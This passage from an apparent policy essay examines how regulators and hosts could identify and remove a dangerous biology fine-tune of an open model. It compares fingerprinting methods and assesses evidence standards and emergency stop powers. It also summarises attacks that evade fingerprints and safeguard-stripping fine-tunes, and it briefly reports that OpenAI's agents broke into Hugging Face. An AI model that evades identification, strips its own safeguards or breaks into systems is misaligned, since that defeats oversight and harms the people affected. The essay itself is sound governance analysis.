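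The researchers tried this on 21 models, which make 210 pairs, and identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained further on about 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The false-match rate holds even if the maker of the second model isn't trusted, but that person can hide a copy by shuffling the copy's units. A second test, which realigns the units first, still worked after the researchers retrained whole layers. Its p-values are approximate, but they were as expected on the 141 unrelated pairs.

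Other researchers use fingerprints, which are compact summaries of a model's weights or internal activity. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on 56 models from seven families and counted two models as related if their similarity score was at least 0.5.

| Method | What it compares | Related pairs missed | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched |
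|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | The weights themselves | 8.3% | 0% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that shuffling does not change | 6.1% | 0% |
| REEF | Internal activity on test questions | 0% | 100% |
| CREF | Internal responses to chosen concepts | 0% | 97.9% |
| AttnDiff | How the model relates words to each other | 0% | 71.4% |
| TrFP | How internal activity changes from layer to layer | 0% | 0% |

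A host that used REEF at this threshold to comply with an order would treat every model in the test as a copy of every other. The problem is partly statistical. With 200 samples, the similarity measure behind REEF can give two sets of random numbers a score of 0.976 out of 1. Correcting the bias lowers that to 0.001, but seven unrelated real models still scored 0.69 on average, probably because models trained on similar text develop similar internal activity.

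The weight-based methods avoided false matches but did poorly on heavily changed models. ICS gave a score of only 0.02 to a version of Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens, and PCS did about as badly on pruned models, which have had parts removed. PCS also can't compare some compressed copies at all, which is a serious weakness because people often compress altered models.

TrFP made no errors, but it is the researchers' own method. *AttnDiff* (2026) likewise reports better results for its own method than the later comparison does. At a threshold of 0.25, the method found every derived model, and 82% of the models it flagged were derived. Tang and colleagues used a stricter threshold and still got far more false matches, so the error rate seems to depend heavily on which models researchers test.

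A method that makes no errors in a small test could still make many on a large host. If it makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. TrFP made no false matches in 672 unrelated pairs, so its false-match rate could be as high as about 0.45%. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reports that Hugging Face had over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023. An error rate of 0.45% would wrongly flag more than 1,300 of them. The true uncertainty is greater because the pairs reuse the same few models. Zhu and colleagues' first test is better suited to searching a large site, because an authority can require an extremely small p-value before it acts.

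### What defeats recognition

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) describes attacks that got past most existing fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. Tang and colleagues were able to train two models to evade TrFP when they knew the test questions but not when they didn't, so an authority would have to keep its questions secret.

Some fingerprints also depend on features that a dangerous fine-tune may lack. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes identifying a model by the internal activity behind its refusals. In tests on 76 derived models, this fingerprint held up best under compression, but pruning and distillation weakened it considerably. 10a Labs describes a common way of removing safeguards that suppresses that activity, so the fingerprint could be least reliable for the models that most worry a regulator.

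A developer can also plant a mark in a model before release. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most marked models kept their marks after further training, and the marks also survived compression. Marking requires a cooperative developer and is too late for weights that are already public. Tansy's developer might agree to add a mark, but whoever made Tansy-Bio probably wouldn't.

Tansy's own mark would not solve the problem either, because every fine-tune of Tansy could carry it. Lineage tests have the same difficulty because they show common ancestry, which Tansy-Bio shares with Tansy and everything else built on it. Tang and colleagues treated all eight models in each family as related, and TrFP gave Llama 2 and a chat model based on it a similarity of 0.9998. An order against Tansy-Bio "and all related models" could therefore remove a harmless legal assistant. It would also miss a new model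 trained on Tansy-Bio's answers, which counts as independent under Zhu and colleagues' definition.

The draft order is therefore binding only for files whose hashes are listed. Modelyard would use a lineage test to find possible copies, starting with Tansy fine-tunes whose pages mention biology, and send them to the agency. The agency would test what they can do and add the dangerous ones to the annex. This is slower than an automatic ban on derivatives, but it avoids a repeat of the Claude Code notice, which took down thousands of repositories because of one sentence about forks.

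### What evidence should be enough

Gorwa and Veale distinguish three grounds for removing a model: what its maker intended, how people have actually misused it, and what it could do. An adapter advertised for undressing people can be removed on the basis of its maker's intent. Tansy-Bio has an innocent description and no known victims, so the only ground for removing it is what it could do, which is the hardest to prove.

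For such cases, they propose standard "evidence packs" that set out what a complaint about a model should contain. For Tansy-Bio, the pack could include the file's hash, the test questions, the model's answers, an expert's assessment of their accuracy, and instructions for repeating the test. Only cleared assessors should see the dangerous details.

The pack should also compare Tansy-Bio with what is already available. A Stanford-led policy brief from 2023, described in ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, calls this difference "marginal risk". If the original Tansy or an ordinary web search gives the same help, removing Tansy-Bio achieves little. Anthropic made a similar argument about Fable 5, and an order that required the comparison would at least have put the government's answer on record.

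The test should apply to the model in the form people can download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that a worst-case assessment of an open model must include what it could do after malicious fine-tuning. That standard makes sense before release but would be far too broad as a ground for removal, because someone could make a dangerous fine-tune from many useful models, including Tansy.

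Hosts are poorly placed to make these assessments. Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023. CEPS wants the EU's AI Office to be able to test models' hacking abilities itself instead of relying on developers' statements, and the same reasoning applies to biology. A repeatable result from one qualified laboratory could be enough for a 14-day order. Before confirming the order, the panel could require a result from a second laboratory that had no part in the first decision.

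### Who has to act, and where

Modelyard can stop downloads from its own site, but other companies may be distributing or running the same file. The regulator could send separate orders to registries such as Ollama, which let people install a model with one command, and to companies that run models for customers. One company, Runware, offered nearly all the harmful image models that Wang and colleagues found on commercial services, so a single order to Runware could cover thousands of them.

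A company that runs Tansy-Bio has more options than a download site. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five kinds of response to a dangerous model: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use it, restricting features, banning certain uses and shutting it down. The company could block virology questions and keep the rest of the service running. It would also need to warn customers and give those with safety-critical systems a fallback. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions are largely unenforceable for open models, so they work only for the copies on the company's own servers.

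If the company denies running Tansy-Bio, an inspector could check the hash of the file on its servers. Identifying the model from its answers alone is harder. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers tests for this, but they are fairly expensive and need access to the original developer's training data.

A cloud provider that only rents out computers may not know which models its customers run. An order to such a provider should name a customer account or server, because a general duty to search would require the provider to inspect every customer's files.

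Hosts can also take milder steps, such as switching off a model's demo. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from 4chan's politics board, to Hugging Face. The company's chief executive at first suggested leaving it up with more warnings and without the tools that let casual visitors try it. But staff couldn't find a way to restrict it to researchers and eventually blocked access. Switching off a demo may be reasonable for a model that produces insults, but it would leave the main danger of Tansy-Bio in place, since one capable person could still download the file.

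For the same reason, geo-blocking would be too weak, so the draft covers every country. It would be easiest to defend if the authorities where Modelyard is based issued it. A regulator elsewhere would face the objections that eSafety met in its case against X, and might have to ask those authorities for help.

### Acting first and reviewing later

The panel reviews the order after Modelyard has removed the file, because a wrongful removal is easier to reverse than a wrongful release. But a government could abuse this argument to keep any model offline indefinitely, so the 14-day limit makes the authority defend its evidence promptly. The panel could lift the order, confirm it for a fixed period, or allow a revised version of the model that passes the same tests.

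Existing law is weak on restoring access. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 40 AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully covered how to coordinate the stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume.

Modelyard should notify the uploader only when it blocks the file, because earlier notice could give people time to save copies. When Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, one user described spending an hour downloading celebrity models in case they disappeared. A host that requires accounts can also ask people who have already downloaded Tansy-Bio to delete it. The message should not explain what the model can do, since some recipients may not know.

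Compensation would make authorities more careful. If the panel finds that the agency had no reasonable basis for the order, the agency could pay Modelyard's costs and the proven losses of customers who relied on the model. Making the agency pay for every order the panel later lifts would go too far, because officials might then hesitate in a real emergency.

### How to avoid advertising the model

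A public order could lead people to the file. Gorwa and Veale describe how an artist's complaint about a model that copied his style prompted others to make more such models. Civitai then emailed him that it was holding a contest for the best imitation. Withdrawal can attract attention too. The creator of DeepNude, an app for undressing women in photographs, took it offline in 2019 and GitHub removed copies, but several copycat versions were on GitHub in late 2023.

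The draft puts the model's name and hashes in a confidential annex. Some sites let users search for models by hash, so a published list would help people find the remaining copies, even though nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash. The agency could immediately publish the legal basis, the type of danger and the number of files, and release the name later if the panel lifts the order. To challenge the order, the uploader would need the full reasons for it, apart from hazardous details.

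The list becomes harder to keep confidential as more hosts receive it. Wang and colleagues propose that hosts exchange hashes, track copies and tell each other when they remove a model. But a site that specialises in preserving deleted models could use the list to find models to preserve. The agency should share the list only with hosts that have agreed to act on it.

Shared lists can also spread a bad decision. Gorwa and Veale report that Hugging Face removed satirical models that imitated Xi Jinping's singing because it said they breached a software licence. If other hosts had automatically copied that decision, the satire would have disappeared from their sites too. A shared list should therefore separate models covered by a reviewed order from those that only broke one host's rules.

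### Emergency powers and their critics

*The Law of Stop* proposes giving governments emergency authority over infrastructure, such as the computers that run AI agents, and creating a duty to keep those agents stoppable. Perez used two language models to classify reports of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. Where someone could have stopped the system, the obstacle was usually a lack of legal or institutional power in cases of informational harm, and a lack of technical means in cases involving physical harm or AI agents. In the Tansy-Bio case, a new law could provide the power to act against Modelyard, but not a way to reach copies on private computers.

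*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that companies report serious incidents to a government agency within 24 hours and that the agency then coordinate containment. It also proposes that developers decide before release what counts as an incident. This suits a company that monitors its own model, but Tansy's developer may never learn about Tansy-Bio. For open models, the duty to report would therefore have to cover hosts and researchers as well.

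*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that shutting down an AI system is fairly simple while it is confined to data centres, but much harder once it has spread to personal computers. Emergency powers over data centres would therefore work best against large models that few people can run at home, and might not stop a small fine-tune like Tansy-Bio.

Critics of restrictions object that open weights are the wrong target. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers have also removed safeguards from a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through its developer's fine-tuning service. Restricting downloads therefore addresses only one route to a dangerous model. This is a good argument against treating closed models as safe, but the developer of a closed model can withdraw a customer's fine-tune from its own servers.

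In July 2026, technology companies sent Washington a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", defending open weights. The letter began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, and soon had 77, including OpenAI, Google and GitHub. The companies asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give startups and researchers more access to computing power. They argued that open models increase competition and give defenders the same tools as attackers, and that closed systems can fail in ways outsiders cannot see.

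ComplexDiscovery notes that many signatories have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and Meta publishes weights. But a recent incident supports the letter's point about defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack because leading American closed models refused to process the evidence. A broad ban could have made that model unavailable. The argument is much weaker against an order for one tested fine-tune, and the letter's objection to premature restrictions doesn't rule out such orders. Hugging Face's and GitHub's signatures matter because the two companies would be among the first to receive them.

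Anthropic and Amazon did not sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He rejected the claim that openness reliably favours defenders, and proposed tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

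### Removal compared with checks before release

Testing before release can prevent the first download, which no removal order can do. Tansy's developer could have tested how easily someone might train the model to help with dangerous biology. If this proved very easy, the developer could have kept the weights private or changed the training data. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that filtering harmful topics out of training data prevents misuse more robustly, though it describes safeguards for open models as immature overall.

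But developers can test only for dangers they think of, and someone may discover a new way to use a model months after its release. A check on Tansy also wouldn't cover knowledge that a later user adds, and the maker of Tansy-Bio is unlikely to submit the fine-tune for testing. Regulators can respond to both problems with a removal order.

In some places, governments also have less power before a model's release than after it. A US executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary programme that gives the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before release, but the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Even a compulsory programme would mostly reach large developers, not the thousands of people who make fine-tunes.

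Hosts could fill part of this gap by checking uploads before making them public. Modelyard could compare every file with its hash list in seconds, and hold a new Tansy fine-tune for a few hours of testing if its description or training data suggested dangerous biology. If testers found a problem, Modelyard could block the model before anyone downloaded it from the site. The delay would affect honest researchers, so it would be easier to justify for a narrow group of models than for every upload. Uploaders could avoid the delay by hiding a model's purpose or choosing a less careful host, and the authority would then need a removal order.
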